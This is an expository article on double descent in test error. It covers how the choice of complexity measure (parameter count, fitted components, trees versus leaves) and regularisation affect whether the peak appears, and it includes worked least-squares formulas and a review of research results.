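# Why double descent depends on how model complexity is measured, and when regularisation makes it disappear

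## The test-error curve and what its horizontal axis stands for

Double descent is a pattern in the errors of statistical and machine-learning models. As a model gains parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), its error on new data falls, then rises to a peak, then falls again. The peak usually occurs near the size at which the model is just large enough to fit its training data perfectly. The pattern attracted wide attention from 2019 onwards because older textbooks taught that error on new data has a single low point, beyond which larger models do worse. Researchers still disagree about what the pattern means, and much of the disagreement is about what the number of parameters, plotted on the horizontal axis, measures and whether it should be called "complexity".

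### Training error, test error and the U-shaped curve

A model learns from training examples, each of which pairs an input with a label, such as a photograph with the word "cat". Training error is the model's average mistake on those examples, and test error is its average mistake on new examples from the same source. Test error matters more to anyone who wants to use the model. Training error tends to be lower than test error because the fitting procedure chose the parameters to make training error small.

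A straight line fitted to data that follow a curve underfits, missing both the training points and new ones. A polynomial with as many coefficients as there are data points can overfit by passing through every training point and swinging wildly in between, which gives zero training error but a large test error.

Statisticians describe the two failures with bias and variance. Suppose someone repeats the whole exercise with many different training sets of the same size and records each model's prediction for one particular input. Bias is the gap between the average of those predictions and the right answer. Variance is how much the predictions scatter around their own average. For squared error,

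expected test error = bias² + variance + noise,

where the noise is the part of the label that no model could predict. Say the right answer is 10. A rigid method that returns 7 from every training set has a bias of −3 and no variance, so (noise aside) its expected squared error is 9. A flexible method that returns 4, 10 and 16 from three training sets has no bias at all, but its variance is 24. The rigid method wins, although it is never right.

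The U-shaped curve comes from a further assumption, that bias keeps falling and variance keeps rising as a model becomes more complex. Test error falls while the drop in bias outweighs the growth in variance, then rises once the growth in variance is larger. The practical advice was to look for the bottom of the U and distrust any model with zero training error.

The equation is an identity and holds for every method, so only the U is open to doubt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, attributes double descent mainly to the variance term, which can rise sharply near the point of perfect fit and fall again beyond it. A plot of test error alone cannot establish this. As *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) points out, test error can keep falling while variance is still rising, provided bias falls faster, so researchers have to measure variance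 itself.

### Fitting the data exactly, and ways of not doing so

Linear regression predicts a label, such as the price of a flat, as a weighted sum of inputs, such as its floor area and number of rooms. It uses the weights that minimise the squared training error. A single training example, with inputs 1 and 2 and label 5, is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary.

A model that uses only the first input can fit the training data exactly in just one way, with w₁ = 5. This is the **interpolation threshold**, the point at which a model can first fit its training data with zero error. In linear regression with n training examples, the threshold is normally at n parameters.

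When the model can use both inputs, the condition becomes w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, which infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). All of these pairs have zero training error, so selecting one requires another criterion. The **minimum-norm solution** is the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. The three pairs have sums of 25, 10 and 5, and no exact fit has a sum lower than 5, so the minimum-norm solution here is (1, 2).

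A **ridge penalty**, usually called weight decay in neural networks, adds λ times the sum of squared weights to the training error. With λ = 5, the weights that minimise this total in the example are (0.5, 1). The model predicts 2.5 where the label is 5, so it no longer interpolates. As λ shrinks towards zero, the weights approach the minimum-norm solution.

**Early stopping** has a similar effect, but works by ending training before the training error reaches its minimum. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weights in small steps that each lower the training error. If it starts from (0, 0) in the example, it moves in a straight line towards (1, 2), and stopping halfway gives (0.5, 1), the same weights as the ridge penalty. The match is exact because there is only one training example. In larger problems the two methods are related but not equivalent. In practice,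 people stop when the error on held-out validation data stops improving.

Ordinary linear regression is limited for studying model size because the data fix the number of inputs. In a **random-feature model**, the analyst chooses the number of features, N. The analyst generates N random transformations of the input, keeps them fixed, and fits only the N weights on their outputs by linear regression. For example, forty random pairs (v, u) turn a single number x into forty features of the form max(vx + u, 0). The analyst can raise N from far below the number of training examples to far above it without collecting new data.

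### The claim of 2019

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off*, reported that the U-shaped curve is only the left-hand part of a longer curve. Past the interpolation threshold, test error fell a second time, contrary to older advice, and typically ended below the bottom of the U. In their random-feature model trained on 10,000 handwritten digits, test error peaked at 10,000 features, where the classifier was no better than guessing. They found the same shape for small neural networks and for methods built from decision trees.

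Their horizontal axis was the capacity of the function class, which they identified with the number of parameters needed to specify one function in the class. The 2019 claim is therefore primarily about parameter counts. The threshold's position also depends on the task. A classifier with K classes produces K outputs, and in their neural-network experiment with n training examples, the threshold came at about n × K parameters. They noted that ImageNet, which has about a million images and a thousand classes, might therefore require a network with a billion parameters to reach interpolation. Many networks trained on ImageNet at the time were smaller, which would put them on the classical U-shaped part of the curve.

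Such peaks were known decades earlier. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces them back at least to work by Opper and colleagues in 1989, followed by LeCun and colleagues in 1991. Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, point to curves on real data that Robert Duin published in 2000 and that closely resemble those of 2019. Belkin and colleagues introduced the name "double descent" and the claim that the pattern is general.

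### Three horizontal axes

Papers on double descent do not all put the same quantity on the horizontal axis. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) uses three different ones.

When the horizontal axis is model size, the training data stay the same and the model grows. Nakkiran and colleagues trained versions of ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, at different widths for up to 4,000 passes through a set of small photographs, with 15% of the labels replaced by wrong ones. Test error peaked around the width at which the network could first fit nearly all its training labels, including the wrong ones. When no labels had been replaced, the same photographs produced a plateau instead of a peak, but a harder set with a hundred classes still produced a peak.

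When the horizontal axis is training time, the model and data stay fixed and only the length of training changes. With noisy labels, a large network's test error fell, rose and fell again. For a medium-sized network that could only just fit the data by the end of training, test error followed an ordinary U-shaped curve, so stopping early worked best. Networks too small to fit the data kept improving with more training.

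When the horizontal axis is sample size, the model stays the same while the training set grows. A linear regression with 100 features, fitted by the minimum-norm rule with no penalty, has its peak test error at about 100 examples. The model has more features than examples to the left of the peak and fewer to the right, so the "modern" regime is on the left, the reverse of its position when the axis is model size. Going from 50 examples to 100 can therefore make the predictions worse. Nakkiran and colleagues found something similar in a translation model. At some model sizes, training on 4.5 times as many sentences raised the test error, because fitting the larger set takes a larger model, which moved the peak towards those sizes.

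Loog and colleagues call a plot of error against sample size a learning curve and a plot of error against the number of features a feature curve. The ratio of examples to features is what matters in both, and several of the physicists who studied the effect early on plotted error against that ratio, which puts the peak at 1. For models that aren't linear, *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, cites work in which a peak can appear where the number of examples equals the number of inputs and also where it equals the number of parameters, depending on how non-linear the model is.

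The training-time result is a problem for measuring complexity by parameter count. The network has as many parameters after 4,000 passes as after one, yet its test error goes through the whole double-descent pattern, so the number of parameters cannot be what changes along the horizontal axis.

### The class and the function

A neural network with a million weights, all set to zero, outputs zero for every input. That function is about as simple as a function can be, even though the model class, meaning all the functions the network could compute with different weights, is vast. A parameter count describes the model class rather than the one function that training picks out, which is what makes predictions on new data.

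Wilson gives a less extreme example, in which a polynomial of very high order is fitted with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. If the data lie on a straight line, the fit is a straight line, because the higher terms would add to the penalty without improving the fit. More complicated data bring the higher terms into use. The model class is huge in both cases, but the complexity of the fit depends on the data and the penalty. Wilson concludes that parameter counting is "a poor proxy for model complexity".

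A larger class can even lead to a simpler function. In the one-example regression above, the exact fit with one input had a sum of squared weights of 25, and a second input brought the minimum down to 5. A third input with the value 2 would bring it to about 2.8. Each added input allows more ways to reach the label 5, including some with a smaller sum of squared weights. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, the preprint of the 2019 paper, showed the same effect on ten data points. The weight norm (rescaled for the number of features) of the curve through the points fell from about 695 with 40 random features to about 159 with 4,000, and the curve became visibly smoother.

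In the 2019 paper's explanation of the second descent, more features allow a better approximation to the smoothest function that fits the data, and smooth functions happen to suit the problems tested. This explanation concerns the selected function, while the horizontal axis measures the class it is selected from. The paper and its critics therefore disagree less than their titles suggest, and neither side disputes the measured test errors.

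Both notions of complexity have problems. The parameter count is at least definite, and anyone can calculate it before training. The complexity of the selected function depends on the data and the training method, and there are several competing ways to measure it. One is the weight norm, but a small norm is an advantage only when the true function is smooth in the sense that the norm measures.

### Whether the peak survives

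Changing the complexity measure can remove the peak, even though it only moves each trained model sideways on the plot and leaves its test error unchanged. If a model with 20,000 features counts as less complex than one with 10,000, its point moves to the left of the peak, and the second descent can fold back onto the first. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that this happens with linear regression, trees and boosting (a method that adds small trees one after another). They argue that the original plots add parameters in two different ways, one after the other, and that the curves return to more traditional shapes when plotted against a measure of the parameters a model effectively uses. They limit this argument to the older statistical methods and do not address deep networks.

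Regularisation is the general name for methods, such as the ridge penalty and early stopping, that keep a model from fitting its data too closely. It changes the trained models, so it can change the heights on the test-error curve. Belkin and colleagues suggested that regularisation had hidden the peak in test error from earlier statisticians. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, go further. They no longer expect a peak with appropriate regularisation, and they think this may be why studies of how language models improve with size generally do not show one. The word "appropriate" matters, because Nakkiran and colleagues saw peaks in networks trained with data augmentation (altered copies of the training images) and in translation models trained with softened labels, both of which count as regularisation of a sort.

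The two questions can have different answers. An unpenalised model trained right at the interpolation threshold predicts badly whichever quantity is on the horizontal axis, and a well-chosen penalty would improve its predictions.

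## How the peak arises in least squares

At the interpolation threshold, an unpenalised linear regression fits the training labels exactly, including any errors in them. Fitting those errors can require very large changes in the weights, which spoil the predictions on new data. Two training examples are enough to show this effect and why extra features reduce it.

### Two examples and a useless feature

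Suppose the true label is the sum of two inputs, so the true weights are (1, 1). The training inputs are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), and the correct labels are 1 and 1.1, but the second label is recorded as 1.3 by mistake. The only weights that fit both recorded labels are (1, 3). The label error of 0.2 moves the second weight by 2 because the examples differ only in the second input, and only by 0.1, so the second weight must account for the whole difference between their labels.

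If each example has a third input, equal to 1 in the first and −1 in the second, which has no effect on the true label, many exact fits exist. The minimum-norm fit has weights of about (1.15, 0.06, −0.15). With the correct labels they would be about (1.05, 0.05, −0.05), so the recording error now moves the weights by a distance of only 0.14. The third input differs so much between the two examples that a small weight on it is enough to fit the error. However, the second weight, which should be 1, is now close to 0 even with correct labels, because the minimum-norm rule gives little weight to an input that hardly varies in the training data.

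### Noise divided by singular values

Let X be the table of training inputs, with n rows (one per example) and p columns (one per feature). The labels are y = Xβ + ε, where β holds the true weights and ε is noise with variance σ². The singular value decomposition, a standard tool of linear algebra, picks out perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, … in the space of weights. Moving the weights one unit along vᵢ changes the training predictions by a vector of length sᵢ, the singular value, in a direction uᵢ. The minimum-norm fit reverses this step: it takes the part of the labels that lies along uᵢ and divides it by sᵢ. The fitted weight along vᵢ is therefore

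(uᵢ·y)/sᵢ = vᵢ·β + (uᵢ·ε)/sᵢ.

The true weight comes through unchanged, and the noise comes through multiplied by 1/sᵢ. In the example with two inputs the singular values are about 1.42 and 0.07, so the fit multiplies noise along the weaker direction by about 14. With the third input, both singular values are about 1.4. (A ridge penalty would put a ceiling on the multiplier.)

When p is larger than n, the training inputs do not vary at all along p − n of the directions, and the minimum-norm rule sets the weight along those to zero. Call the features isotropic if they are uncorrelated and all have variance 1. The excess error, meaning the expected squared error beyond the unavoidable σ², is then

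excess error = squared length of the part of β in the unused directions + σ²(1/s₁² + 1/s₂² + …).

Because the singular values enter as squares, one of them close to zero can outweigh all the others.

### Why the smallest singular value vanishes at the threshold

Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, explains the peak geometrically. With 1,000 independent random features, a new example is a vector with a squared length of about 1,000, and after n earlier examples only about 1,000 − n of that lies outside the space they span. When n is 100, the new example points mostly in a new direction. When n is 999, only about a thousandth of its squared length lies in a new direction. The fit has to match the new label using only that small part, so it divides the noise in the label by a small number. Beyond 1,000 examples no new directions are left, and each further example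 strengthens the weak ones, so the smallest singular value grows again.

A matrix has the same singular values as its transpose, so the argument also works with n fixed and p growing. For large matrices with independent entries, the Bai–Yin law puts the smallest non-zero singular value near |√p − √n|. With 100 examples, that is 5 at 25 features, 1 at 81 and 121, and 10 at 400. *On the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* (Kuzborskij, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2021) points out that this value follows a U-shaped curve as features increase and is lowest where the test error peaks. According to the review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), the same near-singularity also produces the peak in random-feature models and kernel methods.

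### The error formulas

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, let n and p grow together with the ratio g = p/n held fixed. Write r² for the signal strength, which is the squared length of β. For isotropic features the excess error of the minimum-norm fit approaches

σ²·g/(1 − g) for g below 1,

r²(1 − 1/g) + σ²/(g − 1) for g above 1.

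The signal term depends on how much of β the examples capture. The n examples span n of the p dimensions, so on average they capture a fraction n/p = 1/g of the squared length of β and miss the rest.

To estimate the noise term, let T be the sum of the 1/sᵢ², and suppose p is larger than n. Nakkiran estimates that adding one example multiplies T + 1 by about 1 + 1/(p − n). T is 0 with no examples, so multiplying the factors for all n examples and cancelling terms gives T ≈ n/(p − n + 1), which is about 1/(g − 1) when n and p are large. Exchanging n and p gives the estimate for g below 1.

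With r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the formulas give these values:

| g (parameters per example) | Error from missed signal | Error from noise | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 24.75 | 24.75 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 2.50 | 2.59 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.86 |

Predicting zero for every input would give an excess error of 1, so the regression is worse than no model between g = 0.8 and g = 1.33. The second fall ends at g = 2 with an error of 0.75, and every g below 0.75 gives a lower error. After g = 2 the curve climbs back towards 1, because the noise term has little further to fall while the fit misses more of the signal. Hastie and colleagues show that if the noise is at least as strong as the signal, the error keeps falling as g increases past the threshold but never drops below the error of predicting zero.

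Hastie and colleagues hold the training inputs fixed and average only over the noise in the labels, so the missed signal counts as bias and the noise term as variance. Nakkiran averages over the inputs as well, which makes the bias r²(1 − 1/g)² and moves the rest of the missed signal into the variance. The total and the term that diverges are the same either way.

### Reading the curve as a change in sample size

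r² is 1 in every row of the table. If p doubles while n stays the same, the true rule changes too, because the same total signal is spread across twice as many weights. The rows therefore don't show the effect of changing model size on one data set, where the true rule is fixed.

Changing n while keeping p fixed does not change the true rule. With 1,000 features, the rows from the bottom up correspond to about 200, 500, 909, 1,010, 1,111 and 2,000 examples. Going from 500 to 909 examples more than triples the excess error, and the error does not fall back below its value at 500 until there are well over a thousand examples.

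Nakkiran simulated this case with 1,000 features, a signal strength of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, and the average over 50 trials closely followed the formulas. With so little noise, the dip is deeper and nearer the threshold. According to the formulas, the excess error falls to a minimum of 0.19 at 900 examples and is back to about 1 by 990.

### Leaving relevant features out

A true model-size curve needs a fixed rule and fixed data, with a model that uses only some of the relevant features and gradually takes in more. Statisticians call such a model misspecified. Let m be the part of r² that belongs to the features left out. If all the features are independent, nothing in the included ones helps to predict what the omitted ones contribute, so that contribution acts exactly like extra noise in the labels. Hastie and colleagues obtain an excess error of

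m + (m + σ²)·g/(1 − g) for g below 1,

m + (r² − m)(1 − 1/g) + (m + σ²)/(g − 1) for g above 1.

Adding a feature now does something useful on both sides of the threshold, because it lowers m.

Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derived the exact test error of the same kind of model for finite samples with Gaussian features. The average error over data sets is infinite when p is within one of n, although the error for any single data set is finite. One of their cases has 100 relevant features, 40 examples, a signal strength of 1 and a noise variance of 0.04, with features added in random order. Their formula gives a test error (noise included) of 1.04 with no features, 1.72 with 20, about 26 with 38, 1.57 with 60 and 0.67 with all 100. The largest model is the best, but there is no first descent because using no features gives the lowest error below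 the threshold.

The result depends heavily on the order of the features. Belkin, Hsu and Xu also considered a "prescient" order in which the most useful features come first, with the squared weight of the j-th feature proportional to 1/j². By the same formula, the error drops to 0.12 at about 14 features, peaks at 40, and never falls below about 0.44 after the peak. Someone who knows which features matter will therefore get a lower error by stopping well before the threshold. The large model has lower error when the features are individually weak and there is no good way to choose among them.

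A curve between these extremes has the full double-descent shape. Hastie and colleagues let the omitted share of the signal shrink as (1 + g)⁻ᵃ, where a larger a means that the early features carry more of the signal. With a = 2 and the same total signal and noise as in the earlier table (r² = 1, σ² = 0.25), the excess error starts at 1, dips to 0.93 near g = 0.2, rises to the peak, and then falls to its lowest value of 0.84 at g = 3 before rising again. The minimum has moved beyond the threshold because omitting features now adds to the error of small models.

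### What noise and missing features each contribute

At g = 0.9 in this last example, the excess error is about 5.0. Label noise accounts for 2.25 of it, the same as before. The omitted features account for the other 2.77, of which 0.28 is signal the model cannot predict and 2.49 arises because these features act as noise in the fit. Omitted features can therefore raise the peak by more than label noise does.

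Label noise or missing features alone can produce a peak. If the labels have no noise and the model includes every relevant feature, the formulas give an error of zero up to the threshold and r²(1 − 1/g) beyond it, so the error rises but has no peak. *Variational Gaussian Approximation in Replica Analysis of Parametric Models* (2025) uses methods from statistical physics to derive a general condition for the peak. The gap between training and test error diverges at p = n as long as the residual, the part of the labels that the model cannot explain, is not zero. These results apply to the exact minimum-norm fit. Kuzborskij and colleagues found a peak even without noise when gradient descent had run for a limited number of steps.

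A peak can therefore occur even with clean labels. Nakkiran and colleagues reported a peak on the harder image set without added label noise. Their result is consistent with this account, though a linear formula cannot establish the cause in a neural network.

Missing features can be treated as pure noise only if they are independent of the included ones. Hastie and colleagues also studied the opposite situation, in which a few hidden variables determine the label and every feature is a noisy measurement of them. Each new feature adds information about the same hidden variables, and the measurement errors average out. In their examples, with 20 hidden variables, the error past the threshold keeps falling and is lowest for the largest models. This is closer to what people see with neural networks than the isotropic curve, which always eventually rises again if the signal is stronger than the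 noise.

### Exact results for less random data

Most of these formulas assume independent random features. Xu, Shen and Zhao (2026), in *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models*, derive exact limits for a more structured problem. A signal on a circle is a sum of waves with D possible frequencies, and there are D evenly spaced points at which to measure it. The analyst measures a random fraction a of the points and fits a random fraction b of the frequencies by the minimum-norm rule. With a total signal strength of 1 and total noise strength σ², the squared error in the recovered weights approaches

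1 − 2b + (1 + σ²)·b(1 − b)/(a − b) for b below a,

1 − 2a + (1 + σ²)·a(1 − a)/(b − a) for b above a,

and it is infinite at b = a. Belkin, Hsu and Xu had solved the part with b above a and no noise. Xu and colleagues added noise and the other side of the threshold, and their simulations with D = 512 and D = 1,024 closely matched the theory.

The peak is infinite even when σ² is zero, because the frequencies left out of the model distort the fit. The size of this effect depends on a. With a quarter of the points and no noise, the error rises from 1 as soon as the model includes any frequencies, and after the peak it falls to 0.75. With nine tenths of the points, the error first falls from 1 to 0.6, then peaks, and ends at 0.1. This is a full double descent, even though the features are not ordered. The error falls at first because the waves are exactly perpendicular over the whole circle and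 nearly so over most of it, so the missing frequencies distort a small model's fit only slightly. If the analyst measures every point, no non-zero singular value is small, and the error falls in a straight line to zero with no peak.

The formulas imply that fitting every frequency gives the lowest error when σ² is below 1. When σ² is above 1, the noise is stronger than the signal, and it is best to fit nothing.

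The number of peaks can change as well. *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies data in which some examples do not vary along some directions, or in which examples depend on one another. Part of the data table can then become nearly singular at a different ratio from the rest, and each such ratio can produce its own peak. In one simulation, ordinary data gave a single peak at g = 1, and adding copies of each example with some features shuffled produced several. Pooling real gene-expression measurements with synthetic ones from a generative model also produced two peaks, so even in linear regression the threshold need not lie at one parameter per example.

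## Two ways of adding parameters on one axis

A linear regression gains parameters by taking in more features. Other methods have several settings that add parameters, so plotting test error against the total number of parameters requires choosing which setting to raise, and when. Curth and colleagues re-ran the 2019 paper's non-neural experiments on the same kind of data, 10,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. They concluded that each double-descent curve joins two sweeps end to end. Test error falls and then rises in the first sweep and only falls in the second, so the peak is where the two sweeps join.

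### Trees and forests

A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions, each about one feature, such as whether a certain pixel is darker than some value. The end points of the tree are its leaves, and the prediction at each leaf is the average label of the training examples there. The number of leaves is a natural parameter count, but it cannot exceed the number of training examples. It usually stops well short of that, because splitting a leaf whose examples all share a label does not improve the fit to the training data. On the digits, about 2,000 leaves were enough to fit the training data.

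To increase complexity further, Belkin and colleagues grew more full-sized trees, up to 20, and averaged their predictions. The trees differ because the algorithm considers only a random subset of the features at each split. The horizontal axis therefore shows the number of leaves up to about 2,000 and then the number of trees, a measure that Belkin and colleagues called "hybrid".

Curth and colleagues varied the number of trees and the number of leaves separately. When they added leaves with the number of trees fixed, the test error either followed a U-shaped curve or fell and levelled off. When they added trees with the number of leaves fixed, it always fell and then levelled off.

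A toy calculation shows how these shapes combine. Suppose a tree with L leaves has a squared bias of 16/L and a variance of L/4, and averaging B trees divides the variance by B. Real trees resemble one another, so averaging removes less of their variance. The analyst can start adding trees when the first tree has 8 leaves or wait until it has 32.

| Total leaves | Error, adding trees after 32 leaves | Error, adding trees after 8 leaves |
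|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 32 | 8.5 | 2.5 |
| 64 | 4.5 | 2.3 |
| 128 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 512 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The middle column shows a double descent and the right-hand column has no peak, although the total number of leaves is the same in each row. The peak is at 32 only because the analyst switched there. The late switch gives the better model in the end, because large trees have less bias and averaging reduces their variance.

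With real trees, Curth and colleagues could likewise move or remove the peak by switching earlier. The second descent appeared even in forests that never fitted their training data. In the original experiment, the switch coincided with the interpolation threshold because a tree that has fitted all its data cannot grow any further. Curth and colleagues found the same trends on two other image sets, and when they measured the misclassification rate instead of squared error.

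An appendix to the 2019 preprint supports the same conclusion. Belkin and colleagues repeated the forest experiment with bootstrap resampling, which trains each tree on a random sample of the training data, drawn with repeats. A single tree then cannot fit the whole training set, so the switch to averaging comes before interpolation. The curves still looked similar.

Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, repeated the two-stage experiment, measuring test error by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. They switched to the second stage at 2,000 leaves with correct labels and at 10,000 with random labels, because fitting random labels takes one leaf per example. Test error peaked around the switch both times, and the peak was larger with random labels. In both runs the switch was at or just past the threshold, so these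 results alone cannot separate the effect of switching from the effect of reaching the threshold.

### What an extra tree adds

Goulet Coulombe (2020), in *To Bag is to Prune*, had already objected that adding trees regularises a forest through more averaging, and that Belkin and colleagues had mistaken this for added complexity. On this view, a forest's error has one steady descent. Goulet Coulombe attributes this to the way trees grow. The algorithm chooses each split without regard to later ones and never revises it, so later splits cannot change the early ones, which capture real structure. The late splits fit noise, but they differ from tree to tree and largely cancel out in the average.

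Averaging helps ordinary least squares much less, because it estimates all the weights together and so lets useless features distort the weights of useful ones. In a simulation with 100 examples and a growing number of useless features, Goulet Coulombe found that averaged least-squares fits remained far worse than averaged fits from a method that adds one feature at a time. The benefit of the second sweep therefore depends on which models are averaged.

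Buschjäger and Morik (2021), in *There is no Double-Descent in Random Forests*, proposed putting the average size of the trees on the horizontal axis instead of the total. Their argument from learning theory uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. A standard bound on the test error of an averaged classifier depends on the average complexity of its members, so a hundred trees of equal complexity have the same complexity in the bound as one.

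They then trained forests of 256 trees on five data sets of about 15,000 to 45,000 examples, raising the limit on leaves per tree from 2 to 16,384. Test error fell steadily on four sets, but the forests overfitted slightly on the fifth, a set of census records called Adult. For single trees, test error followed a U-shaped curve on four sets and then levelled off because no data were left to split.

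However, Rademacher complexity was a poor guide to how well the models predicted. On four of the five datasets, the forests had a higher Rademacher complexity than single trees but predicted better. Buschjäger and Morik also built a forest that imitated an overfitted tree, and it did not overfit, while a tree that imitated a good forest did overfit. They concluded that the training algorithm matters more than capacity. Their experiments support the single descent, but the bound only weakly supports the claim that extra trees add no complexity. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (Allerbo and Schön, 2026) proposes a measure based on how similar a model's features are for different inputs, and by that measure extra trees do make a forest more complex.

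### Boosting

Gradient boosting also adds trees, but each new tree fits the errors left by the earlier ones. The learning rate is the fraction of each tree's correction that the method applies. If the label is 10 and every tree fits the remaining error perfectly, a learning rate of 0.85 leaves an error of 1.5 after one round and 0.225 after two. With a rate of 0.1, reaching 0.225 takes about 36 rounds.

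Belkin and colleagues used trees with at most 10 leaves and a high learning rate of 0.85 to reach interpolation quickly. They added rounds until the training error was close to zero, then kept the number of rounds fixed and averaged several independently built models. Curth and colleagues again separated the two sweeps. Test error either followed a U-shaped curve or fell and levelled off as rounds were added, but it only fell as models were added to the average. Switching to averaging after fewer rounds moved the peak or removed it. Belkin and colleagues had already noticed that double descent became less apparent at a learning rate of 0.1, which they attributed to regularisation.

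Boosting can also produce double descent without such a join. Allerbo and Schön boosted trees for 100 rounds on small pictures of cats and dogs, changing only the trees' maximum depth, and test error showed double descent as the depth grew. This is consistent with the re-analysis of the 2019 curve, but it shows that a second descent in boosting can come from something other than averaging separate models.

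### Fitted components and excess features

Random Fourier features are wave-like functions of the input, such as cosines, with random directions and frequencies. Belkin and colleagues fitted weights on N of these features by least squares, using the minimum-norm solution when N was larger than the number of examples. Curth and colleagues argue that the minimum-norm rule causes a second quantity to vary, although only N seems to change in this experiment.

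Their argument rests on a proposition about a table X of n training examples with more than n features, in which no example is a combination of the others. Let v₁, …, vₙ be its right singular vectors, the directions in which the training inputs vary. The minimum-norm fit gives exactly the same predictions as a procedure with two steps:

1. Replace every input x by the n numbers v₁·x, …, vₙ·x. This step makes no use of the labels.
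2. Run ordinary least squares on those n numbers.

The reason is that the minimum-norm rule, as before, puts no weight on directions in which the training inputs do not vary. The weights must then have the form c₁v₁ + … + cₙvₙ, and the prediction for a new input x is

c₁(v₁·x) + … + cₙ(vₙ·x).

There are n coefficients and n training labels to match, so only one exact fit exists. Its coefficients are cᵢ = (uᵢ·y)/sᵢ, the same expression as in the least-squares analysis above.

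The earlier case had a single training example with inputs 1 and 2 and label 5, so the only direction is (1, 2)/√5. The example's coordinate along it is √5, and the coefficient that fits the label is also √5, which gives the weights (1, 2). Adding a third input with the value 2 changes the direction to (1, 2, 2)/3 and the coefficient to 5/3. The model now has three weights, but the label still determines only one coefficient. Similarly, a regression with 40,000 features and 10,000 examples has 40,000 weights but only 10,000 fitted coefficients.

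The two-step procedure is a special case of principal component regression. In that method the analyst ranks the directions by how much the inputs vary along them, keeps the top k, and regresses the labels on those. Keeping all n gives the minimum-norm fit. (The usual version first subtracts each feature's average, which removes one direction, and adds an intercept to make up for it.)

Curth and colleagues therefore divide the N features into k **fitted components**, whose coefficients are fitted to the labels, and N − k **excess features**, which only help shape the directions. In the original experiment, a model with 8,000 features had 8,000 fitted components and no excess features, while one with 15,000 features had 10,000 fitted components and 5,000 excess features. The number of fitted components grows up to the threshold, after which only the number of excess features grows.

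Adding fitted components while holding the number of excess features fixed gave a U-shaped error curve. When excess features were added instead, with the number of fitted components fixed, the error fell until it levelled off. Curth and colleagues describe this second sweep as fitting a model of constant size on an increasingly good set of directions. They also found that adding excess features raised the smallest singular value among the retained components, most of all when k was large. The fit therefore magnified label noise less, which accounts for part of the improvement.

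Adding more excess features does not always reduce the error. In the formulas of Hastie and colleagues, the error past the threshold can reach a minimum and then rise again, even though the number of fitted components stays at n. Principal component regression also works well only if the directions with the most variation are the ones useful for prediction, which Curth and colleagues acknowledge is not guaranteed.

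### Peaks wherever the analyst wants them

Separating the two numbers lets the analyst place the switch anywhere. If k stops at 3,000, every further feature is an excess feature, and the regression never fits all 10,000 labels. Curth and colleagues moved the peak or removed it by stopping k at different values, and they again obtained a second descent in models that never interpolate.

They also produced several peaks by alternating between the two ways of adding parameters. In a hypothetical example, an analyst could raise k to 3,000, add 9,000 excess features, raise k again to 10,000, and then add more excess features. If the error rises during the second increase in k, the peak could come as late as 19,000 features, nearly two per example. In their own runs, the training error kept falling while the test error went up and down. The data and the features stayed the same, and only the order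 of the additions changed.

### The starting weights of the neural networks

In their 2019 neural-network experiment, Belkin and colleagues also changed the training procedure at the interpolation threshold. They used networks with a single hidden layer, which easily get stuck in poor fits when they are small. Below the threshold, they therefore started each network from the trained weights of a smaller one and gave only the new units random weights. Above it, they started every network from random weights. They also trained networks below the threshold with a shrinking step size, stopping once a network classified every training example correctly, and those above it with a fixed step size for 6,000 passes through the data.

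Allerbo and Schön re-ran the experiment with 1,000 digits shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. The second descent began exactly where the starting weights changed, and they suspect that the double descent in this case is an artefact of that change. By their feature-similarity measure, the randomly started networks past the change were less complex than the smaller networks before it.

The starting weights are unlikely to explain double descent in networks generally. Belkin and colleagues also trained networks on the digits with random starting weights at every size. The results varied more and the training error no longer fell steadily, but they judged the double descent "still clearly discernible". Allerbo and Schön also saw a double descent as they added hidden units in their cats-and-dogs experiment, where every network started from random weights.

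Cheng and Spiegel ran a cleaner test on a five-layer image network. They trained a network of each width from random weights for the same 200,000 steps. With 20% of the labels replaced by random ones, the test error peaked near the threshold. With all labels random, the average test loss at one width near the threshold was 8.66, compared with 2.30 for a model that gives all ten classes equal probability. The training procedure was the same at every width, so a change in procedure cannot have caused these peaks.

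Averaging affects networks much as it affects trees. Cheng and Spiegel trained many networks at each width and averaged their predicted probabilities. With 20% random labels, averaging 32 or 64 networks made test error fall steadily with width, without a peak. With all labels random, averaging 16 networks shrank the peak but did not remove it.

### Explanation or redescription

In the forest experiment, someone chose when to stop growing the tree and start averaging, and could have done so at any tree size. In linear regression, the analyst applies the minimum-norm rule throughout while raising N, and the number of fitted components stops increasing at the threshold without a separate decision. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that gradient descent started near zero also reaches the minimum-norm solution, so anyone who trains a linear model to completion this way makes the switch without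 intending to.

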